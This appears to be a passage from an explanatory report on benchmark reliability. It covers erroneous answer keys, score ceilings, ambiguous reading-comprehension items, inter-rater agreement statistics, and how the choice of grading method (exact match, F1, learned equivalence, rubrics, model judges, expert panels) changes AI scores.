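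Many of those repairs changed only the written solution, which isn't graded, so the totals do not mean that 73% of the exam was wrong. The models' scores give a rough estimate of how many items had a changed question or answer. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the items whose question or answer the auditors had changed. If the whole gain came from those items, they made up 9.95 / 38.04, or about 26%, of the text-only set. The same division also gives 26% for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. This estimate includes some changed items that were probably answerable as first written, but it is well above the organisers' 15.4%.

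The organisers have since released HLE-Diamond, an edition of 1,000 questions that they cleaned with help from research communities. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, describes it as half reasoning and half knowledge, with images in 272 questions. Artificial Analysis warns that HLE-Diamond scores are not comparable with its earlier results, which came from 2,158 text-only questions. It also grades models that cannot accept images on all 1,000 questions, so they can lose up to 27 points for reasons unrelated to academic knowledge.

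### The ceiling on an honest score

Wrong keys limit the score a system can earn by answering correctly. If 6% of the keys in a 1,000-item test are wrong, a system that is always right will match the other 940 and score 94%. A forecast that some system will reach 95% can then come true only if the system gives at least ten false answers that match the key.

More generally, let *e* be the share of wrong keys, *a* the system's accuracy on the sound items, and *m* the share of wrongly keyed items on which it reproduces the recorded answer:

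$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

A system with 98% accuracy on the sound items would need to match 29 of the 60 wrong answers in the key to score 95%. A solver working independently seldom reaches the same wrong answer as the key, especially when it has to write the answer instead of picking it from a list. A score above the ceiling therefore suggests that the system learned the key, perhaps because its training data included a copy of the test.

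There are more innocent explanations. The question writer and the model may both have relied on the same misleading source. According to one answer key in Humanity's Last Exam, an opened ampoule of medicine can be used for an hour. FutureHouse concluded that the hour applies only to vials and that staff should use an ampoule immediately. It also found slides online that could lead search tools to the exam's answer. The ceiling is also uncertain when it is estimated from a sample. If auditors find 12 wrong keys among 200 items, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%, which puts the ceiling between 90% and 97%.

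A more direct test uses the wrongly keyed items. A system that reproduces far more of the false answers than other systems of similar ability has probably seen them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses unusual agreement with mislabelled items as this kind of diagnostic for individual models.

The ceiling now matters for Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If every disputed answer in the organisers' estimate is wrong, the ceiling is 84.6%, and the model may already be right on 88% of the sound questions. If half of the disputed answers are right, the ceiling is about 92%. Whether a model can score 90% on the original exam therefore depends largely on how many of the disputed answers are correct.

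Wrong answer keys also distort measures of confidence. A model that answers correctly with high confidence looks overconfident when the grader rejects its answer. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the typical gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 percentage points on the items whose question or answer Zhai and colleagues had repaired.

### Deleting the questions that models fail

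Cleaning a test by removing the questions that strong models get wrong can remove good questions too. Of the flagged questions that the verifier checked in the cybersecurity audit, 238 had wrong keys and 653 had right ones. Deleting them all would have lost the 653, which are among the most useful questions in the test because most current models share a mistake on them and a better model might not.

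A bias remains even if people review each failure and delete only the questions that really are debatable. Suppose that two systems, A and B, take a test of 200 items, 40 of them debatable. Each system gets 120 of the 160 sound items right and matches the key on 20 of the debatable ones, but A matches one half of these and B matches the other. Both score 70%. The reviewers look only at A's failures and delete the 20 debatable items among them:

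| Procedure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Delete debatable items that A failed | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| Delete all debatable items | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Every deletion was reasonable, but two equally good systems now appear 11 points apart. A company that cleans a test by investigating its own model's failures could create this gap unintentionally.

A blind review avoids the bias. Reviewers receive the failed items mixed with items that the system passed, without knowing which is which or how the system answered, and apply the same rule to both. If they can't review the whole test, a random sample of the other items at least lets them estimate how many errors they would miss. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* made this comparison and found errors in 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of the random ones, so removing only the flagged errors would have left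 many behind.

Alibaba's internal experts considered the models' answers along with the outside reviewers' judgments, so the review was not blind in this sense. Scores may therefore have risen partly because the models' answers influenced which errors were found. The audit also concentrated its repairs on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check answers most reliably, and put items from fields where answers are harder to check in the uncertain group. A test that kept only the certified items would have fewer mistakes but cover a narrower range of knowledge.

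### Keeping corrected scores comparable

Even good corrections to an exam can make models appear to improve when they haven't changed. Zhai and colleagues list scores on both the original and revised exams for seven models. All seven scored higher on the revised exam, by 7.8 to 11.5 percentage points, and their ranking stayed the same except that one tie was broken. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, so a forecast that it would pass 45% would be correct only on the revised exam.

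Designers should therefore keep the old edition available, so that testers can link the two scales as they would after replacing items. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in how scores move on two versions of a test could take 23 to 31 shared systems, so seven give only a rough conversion. Releasing corrections separately from other changes also helps. In a single update to AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis repaired faulty questions, removed ones that had become too easy and added new ones. It rightly warns that the old and new scores are not directly comparable.

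## Why reading questions have more than one defensible answer

Ambiguous items, which no corrected key can settle, arise in reading tests for several reasons. The following passage, invented for illustration, is five sentences long:

> Ruth told her sister that she had missed the last ferry. The harbour office was dark, so the two of them walked up the hill to the Crown, where the landlord gave them the room over the kitchen. In the morning he waved away Ruth's purse. "Your father mended my roof," he said. Ruth left two notes under her saucer and did not look back.

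### Five sources of disagreement

Who missed the ferry? "She" could be Ruth or her sister, and the grammar allows both. This is *unclear reference*.

"The Crown", "the room over the kitchen" and "up the hill at an inn" are all true answers to the question "Where did the sisters sleep?" They differ only in length and detail, but a program that compares text would treat them as three different answers.

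Most British readers would say that Ruth left money under the saucer, but a reader who calls paper money "bills" might picture two written messages. The passage relies on *unstated background knowledge* about the word "notes".

People differ in how far they will infer beyond the text. Suppose a passage doesn't state whether a landlord paid Ruth's father for mending the roof, but a remark at breakfast suggests that the landlord still owed the family a favour. Asked whether the landlord had paid, one reader could reasonably answer "probably not", while a stricter reader would answer that the passage doesn't say.

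Questions that require *interpretation of motive* can have several defensible answers. A pupil asked why Ruth left the notes could say that she was proud, fair-minded, unwilling to owe anyone a favour, or tipping for breakfast. A teacher would probably give full marks for any of these if the pupil argued for it. Questions about a story's theme raise the same difficulty.

A few extra words would settle the questions about the ferry, the bedroom and the notes. The other two are harder to fix because spelling out the answer would leave the reader nothing to infer, as with the clerk who found a wallet.

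### How SQuAD scored human readers

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) avoided most questions about motive by requiring every answer to be a stretch of words copied from the passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built SQuAD by paying crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. When the researchers examined 192 of the questions, they found that 6.1% still had no unique answer or had an answer they disagreed with.

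SQuAD measured human performance by collecting at least two more answers to each test question, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes. It treated the second person's answer as the human attempt and the other answers as the key. The human attempt matched the key exactly on 77.0% of the questions. Most mismatches came from optional words. For example, one person might highlight "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

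This method understates how well careful people read. Suppose that everyone understands a question, but 60% of readers choose the short phrase and 40% the long one. A person whose answer must match at least one of two other readers' answers will succeed 76% of the time. A system that always gives the short phrase, and needs to match any one of three readers, will succeed 93.6% of the time:

$$0.6\,(1-0.4^2) + 0.4\,(1-0.6^2) = 0.76, \qquad 1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$$

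The system looks almost 18 points better than people who made no mistakes. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) also concludes that SQuAD's method probably underestimated human performance, and adds that modest pay may have lowered the human score further.

Other methods can also give a lower figure. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a similar test based on news articles, reported a human F1 score of 0.807 on SQuAD using its own method, while SQuAD's own figure was 0.905. (F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.) "Human level" on the same dataset therefore differed by about ten points depending on who measured it.

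### The headlines of January 2018

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives human scores on SQuAD 1.1 of 82.304% for exact matches and 91.221% for F1. In January 2018, a system from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44% for exact matches, which drew headlines such as Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). It beat the human score by 0.136 percentage points, or about 14 questions in a test set of roughly 10,000. Microsoft's system scored 82.650%, according to the World Economic Forum's *These robots beat humans in the Stanford reading test* (2018).

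Optional words lower human scores most on exact match. On F1, systems did not pass the human score until September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). A forecast that AI would beat people on SQuAD by the middle of 2018 would therefore have come true on exact match but failed on F1, the test's other official measure.

Critics at the time mostly objected to the word "read". The Next Web quoted Gary Marcus, who argued that the test showed machines could highlight relevant passages, not that they understood them. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2018) said the result was an academic milestone, but the comparison with human readers was less impressive than it seemed. These objections concern what SQuAD measures, so they would stand even if the human score had been perfectly accurate.

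SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer, and its human score came from a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. Systems still passed the human F1 score within ten months. By the time Declerck and colleagues wrote, the best systems led people in exact match by 8.3 points on version 1.1 and by 4.1 on version 2.0. The vote may partly explain why the gap was smaller on version 2.0, but the questions had changed too.

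### Correct but debatable

Google's Natural Questions dataset uses real search queries, typed by people who were not trying to write good test items. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) describes how annotators read a Wikipedia page and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer, such as a name. Four experts then graded a sample of 139 long answers, first alone and then together until they agreed on each one. They did the same for short answers.

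The experts found that they needed a grade between right and wrong. They called an answer "correct (but debatable)" if a reasonable person could be satisfied with it and another reasonable person could doubt it. The grades came out as follows:

| Consensus grade | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues counted debatable answers as correct, which made the annotators right on 90% of long answers. Counting them as wrong would have lowered the figure to 59%. They argue that a debatable answer would still be very useful to someone using a search engine. That makes sense for a search product, but a forecaster has to know whether the testers counted debatable answers as correct.

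Short answers varied widely. When asked where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, 25 annotators gave 11 distinct answers, all correct. Fourteen annotators chose "to the lungs" or part of that phrase. Six wanted something more precise, such as a named valve and arteries, and five decided the page had no adequate short answer.

Pooling people's answers also raises the score on this dataset. A single annotator scored 73.4 on a combined measure of precision and recall for long answers. A "super-annotator" that gave the most popular answer among 20 people, or no answer if too few had found one, scored 87.2. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that a model trained on many people's answers can beat a single annotator in the same way. A system that beats an individual's score on such a test may therefore have learned only what most people would say, without reading any better than they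 do.

For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to find every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from an open version of this dataset, in which the reader gets no page and has to search Wikipedia. In the test set, 56% of the questions had more than one answer. The release date of the first Harry Potter film, for instance, could be 4 November 2001, when it premiered in London, or 16 November, when it opened in cinemas. A question about how many sacks the American footballer Clay Matthews made has different answers for the father and son of that name.

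The most common problem was an unclear reference to an event, found in 39% of a sample of 100. Many of the ambiguities appear only after some research. For example, the film question seems clear to a person who has never heard of the premiere. The 56% figure comes from a test set that includes extra difficult questions, and it would probably be lower for a test that supplies a fixed passage, since the reader has fewer places to find a competing answer.

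### Disagreement that remains with more raters

If people disagreed only because they were careless, asking more of them would make the right answer clear. Two studies tested this with *natural language inference*, a task in which people read one statement and judge whether another follows from it. The task tests inference beyond the text using only two short statements.

In the first, *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, also from 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 50 people rate each of 500 sentence pairs on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which random errors around one true answer should produce. The other could use several curves if the ratings formed separate clusters.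 This second model found a substantial second cluster for 20% of the pairs, and across the dataset the extra clusters tended to predict the ratings that had been set aside, which they would not have done if they came from random errors.

One of these disagreements was about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. The researchers expected more context to settle such cases, so they ran another experiment in which people judged single words, then sentences, then sentences with a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for sentences with a paragraph. Fatigue from longer reading may explain some of that increase, but the evidence for separate clusters also rose between words and sentences, and it did not fall when people saw the paragraph. Extra context gives readers more to interpret, so a designer can't assume that a longer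 passage will make a question clearer.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new judgments on each of 4,645 items from three datasets. The majority answer changed on about 11%, 25% and 32% of the items in the three datasets, respectively. The two higher figures come from items that the researchers chose because only three of the original five raters had agreed. Those changes amount to about 4% and 5% of the full development sets the items came from.

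Two of their items show why five raters are too few:

| First statement | Does this follow? | Original five raters | 100 new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise | The person is falling to safety | 3 yes, 2 unclear | 50 yes, 50 unclear |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | The woman is listening to music | 3 yes, 2 unclear | 7 yes, 93 unclear |

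The headphones and parachute items originally received identical votes. When 100 raters answered them, a clear majority chose the opposite of the recorded answer on the headphones item, so its key needed to change. Raters split evenly on the parachute item, so no key with a single answer could be right for it.

Nie and colleagues also found that the language models of 2020 were right on about 90% of the items where people agreed most and on about 50% where they agreed least. Most of the models' shared mistakes were on items with low agreement. If this holds for newer models, the last few points on a reading benchmark depend largely on guessing which answer a divided group of raters favored. Scores might then level off at 94% because the remaining questions have no agreed answer, and a forecaster could mistake this for a slowdown in progress.

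### QuALITY and long texts

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) tried to create hard questions with clear answers about texts of up to 6,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories and magazine articles. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or experience in literature or teaching, to write four-option multiple-choice questions.

Each question then went through two checks. In the first, five people saw the text for 40 seconds and had 5 more seconds to answer. If most of them failed but people who read the whole text succeeded, the question counted as hard and its writer earned a bonus. In the second, another three or five people read the text without a time limit, answered every question, and said whether each had a single best answer. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if more than half of the judgments favoured one answer and most of the readers called the question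 answerable and unambiguous. This left 6,737 of 7,620 questions, at a cost of $9.10 each.

Three new readers then answered 367 of the surviving questions, and their majority vote matched the answer key on 93.5%. This baseline favors people more than SQuAD's does, because a vote cancels out individual mistakes. The best model at the time scored 55.4%.

But the payment scheme may have hidden some disagreement. Readers earned an extra 50 cents for each question on which both their answer and their judgment of whether the question was clear matched the majority's. This encouraged them to read carefully, but it also rewarded anyone who saw two good answers and guessed which one the others would choose.

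Current scores for the leading models on SQuAD and QuALITY are hard to find. The best F1 scores on the two versions of SQuAD had already reached 95.38 and 93.01 in 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, and developers have little reason to advertise results on a test with so little room for improvement. Researchers still use QuALITY for other purposes. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), for example, uses its articles to study whether a small set of extra trained weights can store a document's contents.

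A leading model would very probably do well on QuALITY now, since such models answer most of the much harder questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but a score of 96% would be hard to interpret. The 6.5% of questions on which the human vote differed from the answer key include both human mistakes and defensible alternative readings. A model could therefore score above 93.5% by reading more accurately than people or by matching the preferences of the people who wrote the key. Forecasters predicting QuALITY scores had to accept this uncertainty near the top of the scale.

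### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Before deciding what to do about disagreement, a designer needs to measure it. The simplest figure is the percentage of answers on which two graders agree, but two people who accept nearly everything will agree often without reading carefully. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement that chance would produce if each grader kept the same overall rate of accepting answers, *p*ₑ:

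$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose that two graders mark 100 answers to the question about Ruth's motive:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| A rejects | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would accept 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.640 of the answers and both would reject 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.040, which makes *p*ₑ about 0.679. Then

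$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.679}{1 - 0.679} \approx 0.38$$

So 80% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds. If the graders had instead both accepted 40 answers, both rejected 40, and disagreed on the other 20, with each accepting 10, they would still agree on 80%, but chance agreement would be only 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each grade is, so designers should publish the whole table. Pang and colleagues had the same problem with Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can handle more than two raters. They report a median alpha of 0.71 for the answers to the reading questions. But because nearly everyone called the questions clear, they preferred a percentage for those verdicts, which showed 92.6% agreement with the majority.

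Kappa also doesn't show why graders disagree. The 20 disputed answers in the table could come from two tired graders or from two careful ones with different standards. The table does give one clue, which is how many of the 20 each grader accepted. If A had accepted all 20 and B had rejected them, A would clearly be the more lenient grader, and the instructions would probably need work.

### Telling noise from real disagreement

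The parachute and headphones items show how more raters can help, provided they pay attention. Nie and colleagues were studying disagreement, so they could not treat low agreement as a sign of carelessness. Instead, they tested raters on items that almost everyone answers the same way. Raters had to pass five of these before starting, and about one in ten of their later items was also a test item. Anyone who scored below 75% on them could not continue.

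After such a check, the split among raters is informative. If opinion on an item is evenly divided, five raters will split 3–2 in 62.5% of cases and agree unanimously in about 6%. If 93% of people favour one answer, five raters will still produce the wrong majority about three times in 1,000, so a benchmark of 10,000 such items would contain about 30 of these errors. A sensible way to save effort is to start with five raters and recruit 20 or more only for the items on which they split.

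Written reasons can reveal why raters disagree with fewer people. A rater who says that Ruth left two letters, and explains that "notes" means messages, has found a gap in the passage. Another who says that Ruth left nothing, and quotes only the landlord's refusal, has probably missed the last sentence. Declerck and colleagues recommend collecting reasons for this purpose, and because people tend to answer more carefully when they must justify their answers.

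Graders can then read one another's reasons and grade again, as the four Natural Questions experts did when they met. If a grader changes a mark after noticing an overlooked sentence, the first mark was an error, but if graders have seen the same evidence and still disagree, the item is ambiguous. The designer should keep the marks from both rounds, because people sometimes defer to a senior or more confident colleague, and agreement after a meeting can hide a disagreement that other readers will have.

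### What to do with an ambiguous item

Rewriting the question is best when the ambiguity is accidental. Min and colleagues asked annotators to make the smallest change that would leave a question with one answer, such as adding "in cinemas" to the film question. This works well when a reference, a date or the expected level of detail is unclear. For the roof question, a designer could add "Answer 'not stated' if the passage does not say", which tells readers how much inference to allow.

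A related approach is to let the system ask what the question means. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a suitable clarifying question. A helpful assistant should often ask for clarification, but testing this measures a different skill, and the designer of a fixed test would have to script the user's reply.

*Accepting several answers* suits questions like the one about the right ventricle, but it is hard to decide which answers to accept. If a designer accepts any answer that at least one of five raters gave, a slip that 7% of people make will end up in the answer key about 30% of the time. It is safer to require support from several raters or a written reason that other graders find convincing. Some questions have no complete list of answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes these open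 questions from ambiguous ones. Everyone understands the request "Suggest a title for the story about Ruth" in the same way, but nobody could list all the good titles, so the designer would need a person or a model to judge unfamiliar answers.

*Scoring against the spread of human answers* tests how well a system predicts disagreement among people. The system gives a probability for each answer, and the tester measures how far those probabilities are from the shares of people who chose each one. Nie and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two match and at most 1. On the parachute item, a system that answered "50% yes, 50% unclear" would have a distance of 0, while one that was certain of "yes" would have a distance of 0.56. The average distance between a second group of 100 people and the first group was 0.04 to 0.07, and no model of the time got below 0.2.

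Scoring systems against the distribution of human answers is the most faithful way to treat a truly divided item, but it needs many raters. Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents for ten judgments, so 100 judgments on one short item cost up to $5. A QuALITY reader earned about $14.63 for reading a text and answering its 20 questions, so 100 readers would cost about $73 per question. The result also depends on who the raters are, so Declerck and colleagues want designers to describe their raters and publish each rater's answers. A system can also earn a good score by reproducing a common misreading.

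Dropping a disputed item takes the least work and leaves the cleanest answer key, but ambiguity is not spread evenly. Questions about motive cause disputes much more often than questions about dates and names, so a designer who drops every disputed item gradually turns a test of understanding into a test of finding facts. Suppose a test has 120 literal questions and 80 interpretive ones, and reviewers drop 6 of the literal questions and 32 of the interpretive ones. The interpretive share falls from 40% to 30%. If a system answers 95% of literal questions and 70% of interpretive ones correctly, its score would rise from 85% to 87.6% without any improvement in the system.

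QuALITY shows that screening need not go that far. In a sample of 500 questions from the dataset, Pang and colleagues judged that 27.8% required interpretation or an understanding of symbolism. Multiple choice helps because readers who would describe Ruth's motive in different words may still agree on the best of four options. But choosing an option is easier than explaining the motive unaided, so the format also changes the skill being tested. The screening also slightly disfavored hard questions, because individual readers called 92.8% of them clear, compared with 95.1% of the easy ones.

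The drift towards literal questions is easier to see in *L-Eval* (2023), a test of how models handle long documents. Its designers took 202 questions from QuALITY, corrected or deleted the faulty ones, and found that a reader could answer most of the questions from extracted paragraphs. One question is why the character Syme accepted a mission, and the answer key gives the reason that he expected a reward along the way. To make models use the whole story, the designers added questions such as how many words it contains and who speaks the longest piece of dialogue. The answers to these added questions can't be disputed, but a reader could get them all right without understanding why Syme accepted the mission.

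A designer who wants to forecast progress in reading should group questions with more than one defensible answer separately, decide how to grade them before any system takes the test, and publish the score both with and without them. If a system rises from 85% to 95% on the clear questions and stays at 60% on the ambiguous ones, forecasters can see that it improved only on the clear ones.

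## Grading open answers

An open answer is one that a system writes in its own words instead of choosing an option or copying a phrase. Designers can grade such answers with text matching, a small trained model, a general language model or a panel of experts. A written rubric can guide the models and the experts. The choice of method can change a score by more than 50 points and change which system ranks first.

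The story of Ruth's night at the Crown offers a small test of each method. Suppose the question is why the landlord refused Ruth's money, and the answer key reads "Her father mended his roof". Three systems reply as follows:

- "He owed her family a favour" is right, but it shares almost no words with the key.
- "His father mended her roof" is wrong, because it swaps the two families.
- "Her father had mended his roof for nothing" gives the right reason and adds a detail that the passage leaves open, since the landlord may have paid for the work at the time.

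### Exact match and word overlap

For *exact match*, a program lowercases the reply and the answers in the key, removes punctuation and articles, and accepts the reply only if it is then identical to one of those answers. All three replies fail, which is correct for the swapped answer, wrong for the favour answer and arguably too harsh for the third.

*Word-overlap F1* gives partial credit. The program works out what share of the reply's words appear in the key (precision, *P*) and what share of the key's words appear in the reply (recall, *R*), then combines the two:

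$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in reply} + \text{words in key}}$$

If the key lists several answers, the reply gets its best score against any of them.

| Reply | Shared words | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He owed her family a favour | 1 | 0 | 2 / (5 + 5) = 0.20 |
| His father mended her roof | 5 | 0 | 10 / (5 + 5) = 1.00 |
| Her father had mended his roof for nothing | 5 | 0 | 10 / (8 + 5) = 0.77 |

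The only wrong reply gets a perfect score because F1 ignores word order. Real tests contain similar cases. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) describes a SQuAD question whose key was "NP is not equal to co-NP". The different statement "P is not equal to NP" scored 0.84 against that key. On another question, the key was "Napoleon's", and "Napoleon" scored 0.

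Bulian and colleagues asked people to compare systems' answers with the answer key wherever the two did not match exactly. The raters judged 55% of these answers to be at least as good as the key's. Exact match underrated some systems more than others, which distorted the apparent rate of progress. An older system, BiDAF, scored 71.6% by exact match and 83.3% by human grading, while Luke, which led the public ranking at the time, scored 89.8% and 96.8%. Luke's lead was about 18 points by exact match but only 13.5 by human grading. Part of the apparent progress probably came from Luke better matching the length of the phrases in the key.

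String matching can also hide progress, as it did when language models began to answer in full sentences. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) hand-graded the answers of 12 systems to 301 search questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human grading. When the prompt included 64 sample questions with short answers, the same model scored 33.9% and 75.8%. The samples raised its exact-match score mostly by showing it the expected format, since its human-graded score rose by only about four points. With the samples, it ranked eleventh of the 12 systems by exact match and first by human grading, so a forecaster who saw only the exact-match scores would have thought that large language models were worse than earlier systems.

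String matching distorts rankings more on some tests than on others. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared five systems on two sets of questions. On Natural Questions, switching from string matching to human grading swapped the top two systems and moved the last one up to third. On TriviaQA, both methods produced the same order.

### Learned equivalence

Bulian and colleagues trained a small language model, BEM, on their human judgments to compare answers. Raters had first said whether the new answer was completely different from the recorded one. If it wasn't, they said whether it would tell the person asking at least as much, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading. If not, they identified what was missing or superfluous. BEM takes the question and both answers and estimates the probability that a rater would accept the new one.

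BEM's grades matched the raters' on about 90% of test pairs. Accepting every answer with an F1 above 0.5 matched the raters' grades on 76%, and choosing the best cut-off raised that to 83%. The overall scores BEM gave BiDAF, Luke and a third system were all within 1.4 points of the human-graded scores.

BEM is not given the passage. Bulian and colleagues tried including it, but accuracy fell slightly, perhaps because only 2–3% of their examples needed it. Grading the favour answer does require it, since "mended his roof" implies a favour only if you know that the landlord said it while refusing payment. BEM would probably reject that answer. It would probably accept "for nothing", because it tends to accept answers with extra detail, even when the detail is invented.

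This weakness matters more for systems that write long answers. In Kamalloo and colleagues' comparison, BEM scored InstructGPT 4 points higher without sample answers than with them, while human graders scored it 4 points lower.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a written rule about what an answer must contain, what it may add and what disqualifies it. People and models can both apply one. A rubric for the landlord question might read:

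- Accept an answer that mentions the repaired roof or a favour owed to Ruth's family.
- Reject an answer that reverses who helped whom or gives a different reason.
- Mark an answer "debatable" if it gives an accepted reason and adds something that the passage neither states nor contradicts.

Under this rubric, the favour answer is right, the swapped answer is wrong and "for nothing" is debatable. But a grader following it would have to reject "out of gratitude", a good answer that the rubric's writer didn't think of. A careless grader could also use the first rule to accept "He owed her family a favour because her father had lent him money".

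*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) shows how designers can find such gaps before they publish a test. The benchmark is Google's revision of a set of short factual questions, and a model judge grades the replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas and colleagues had a judge grade each reply ten times with high randomness, then read the replies whose grades varied most. The judge was inconsistent about approximate numbers, extra information, and replies that hedged or said the answer was hard to find.

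They then rewrote the rubric. A reply that lists several possible answers now counts as attempted only if it gives one as its final answer. For numerical answers, the key now gives an accepted range. Counts up to 50 must be exact, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. Under the old rule, the judge had rejected a figure of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle because the key had 2,111,578. Adding the ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

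Two sensible rubrics can still grade the same answer differently. Under the SimpleQA Verified rubric, extra detail is fine unless it contradicts the key, so "for nothing" would pass. Bulian and colleagues' raters could have rejected it for adding misleading information. The lenient rule makes sense for testing what a model knows, but a reading test should catch answers that claim the passage says more than it does.

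A rubric must also specify how to score replies that do not attempt an answer. Haas and colleagues report a score that they also call F1, but it combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and does not measure word overlap. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, which gave it an F1 of 28.3. GPT-4.1 attempted nearly all of them, got 40.1% of its attempts right and scored 39.9. Claude Opus 4 would score higher than GPT-4.1 if the designers counted only attempted questions.

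### Model judges

A model judge reads the question, the answer key, the rubric and the reply and writes a verdict, and a program extracts the grade from that verdict. A current model with a clear rubric would very probably accept the favour answer and reject the swapped one. Neither string-matching method does both. The model's grade for "for nothing" would depend on the rubric.

When the answers are short facts, the choice of judge may hardly matter. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), judges based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 replies. Most disagreements were over replies that Gemini had marked partly correct or put in a catch-all category.

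Longer answers are harder to grade. When Kamalloo and colleagues used InstructGPT as the judge, it scored the model version without sample answers at 77.1% and the version with them at 67.8%, while human graders ranked the two the other way around. The version without samples wrote long replies, and the human graders rejected 86 of them. Of those 86, InstructGPT accepted at least 30 that contained details the human graders could not trace to a source. GPT-4 as the judge accepted only nine such replies.

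*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested ten more recent judges on four sets of answers that people had already graded. No judge was the most accurate on all four. Replacing the smallest of four related judges with the next size up clearly improved accuracy on two of the sets, but none of the later upgrades it tested made a reliable difference. On one set, a judge with 32 billion parameters was slightly less accurate than one with 1.7 billion.

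In three of the sets, the judge had to choose the better of two answers, and irrelevant features affected the choice. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the answers on the hardest set, the smallest judge changed 32% of its verdicts and one of the strongest changed 14.7%. Adding a harmless, generic sentence to an answer also affected the verdicts, much more for the weak judges than for the strong ones.

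Letting several judges vote reduces grading errors only if the judges make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues took repeated verdicts from one small judge and found that its errors were almost perfectly correlated. A single verdict was right 46.3% of the time, a majority of three 47.5% and a majority of five 48.2%. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

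The program that extracts the grade can also cause errors. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two judges debated each pair of answers, and the software recorded any unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first answer. The debates appeared to improve accuracy by up to 32 points. But the software had not kept the raw replies, so nobody could tell how much of the gain came from the debates rather than from how the software handled unreadable verdicts.

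### Expert panels and GDPval

A panel of careful readers would accept the favour answer, reject the swapped one and probably argue about "for nothing". No answer key can list all the good answers for professional work, so designers usually measure every other grader against expert judgment. Epoch AI would extend the approach used at the mathematical olympiad to law reviews, machine-learning conferences and short-story contests. These tests would be realistic, but an editor's decision is hard to reproduce when testing the next model.

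The professionals who grade GDPval see the work without labels and explain each ranking. Patwardhan and colleagues convert each comparison with the human expert's work into a score of 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. They define the agreement between two graders as

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

averaged over the pieces of work. A win and a tie therefore count as half agreement. By this measure, the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 66% of the time.

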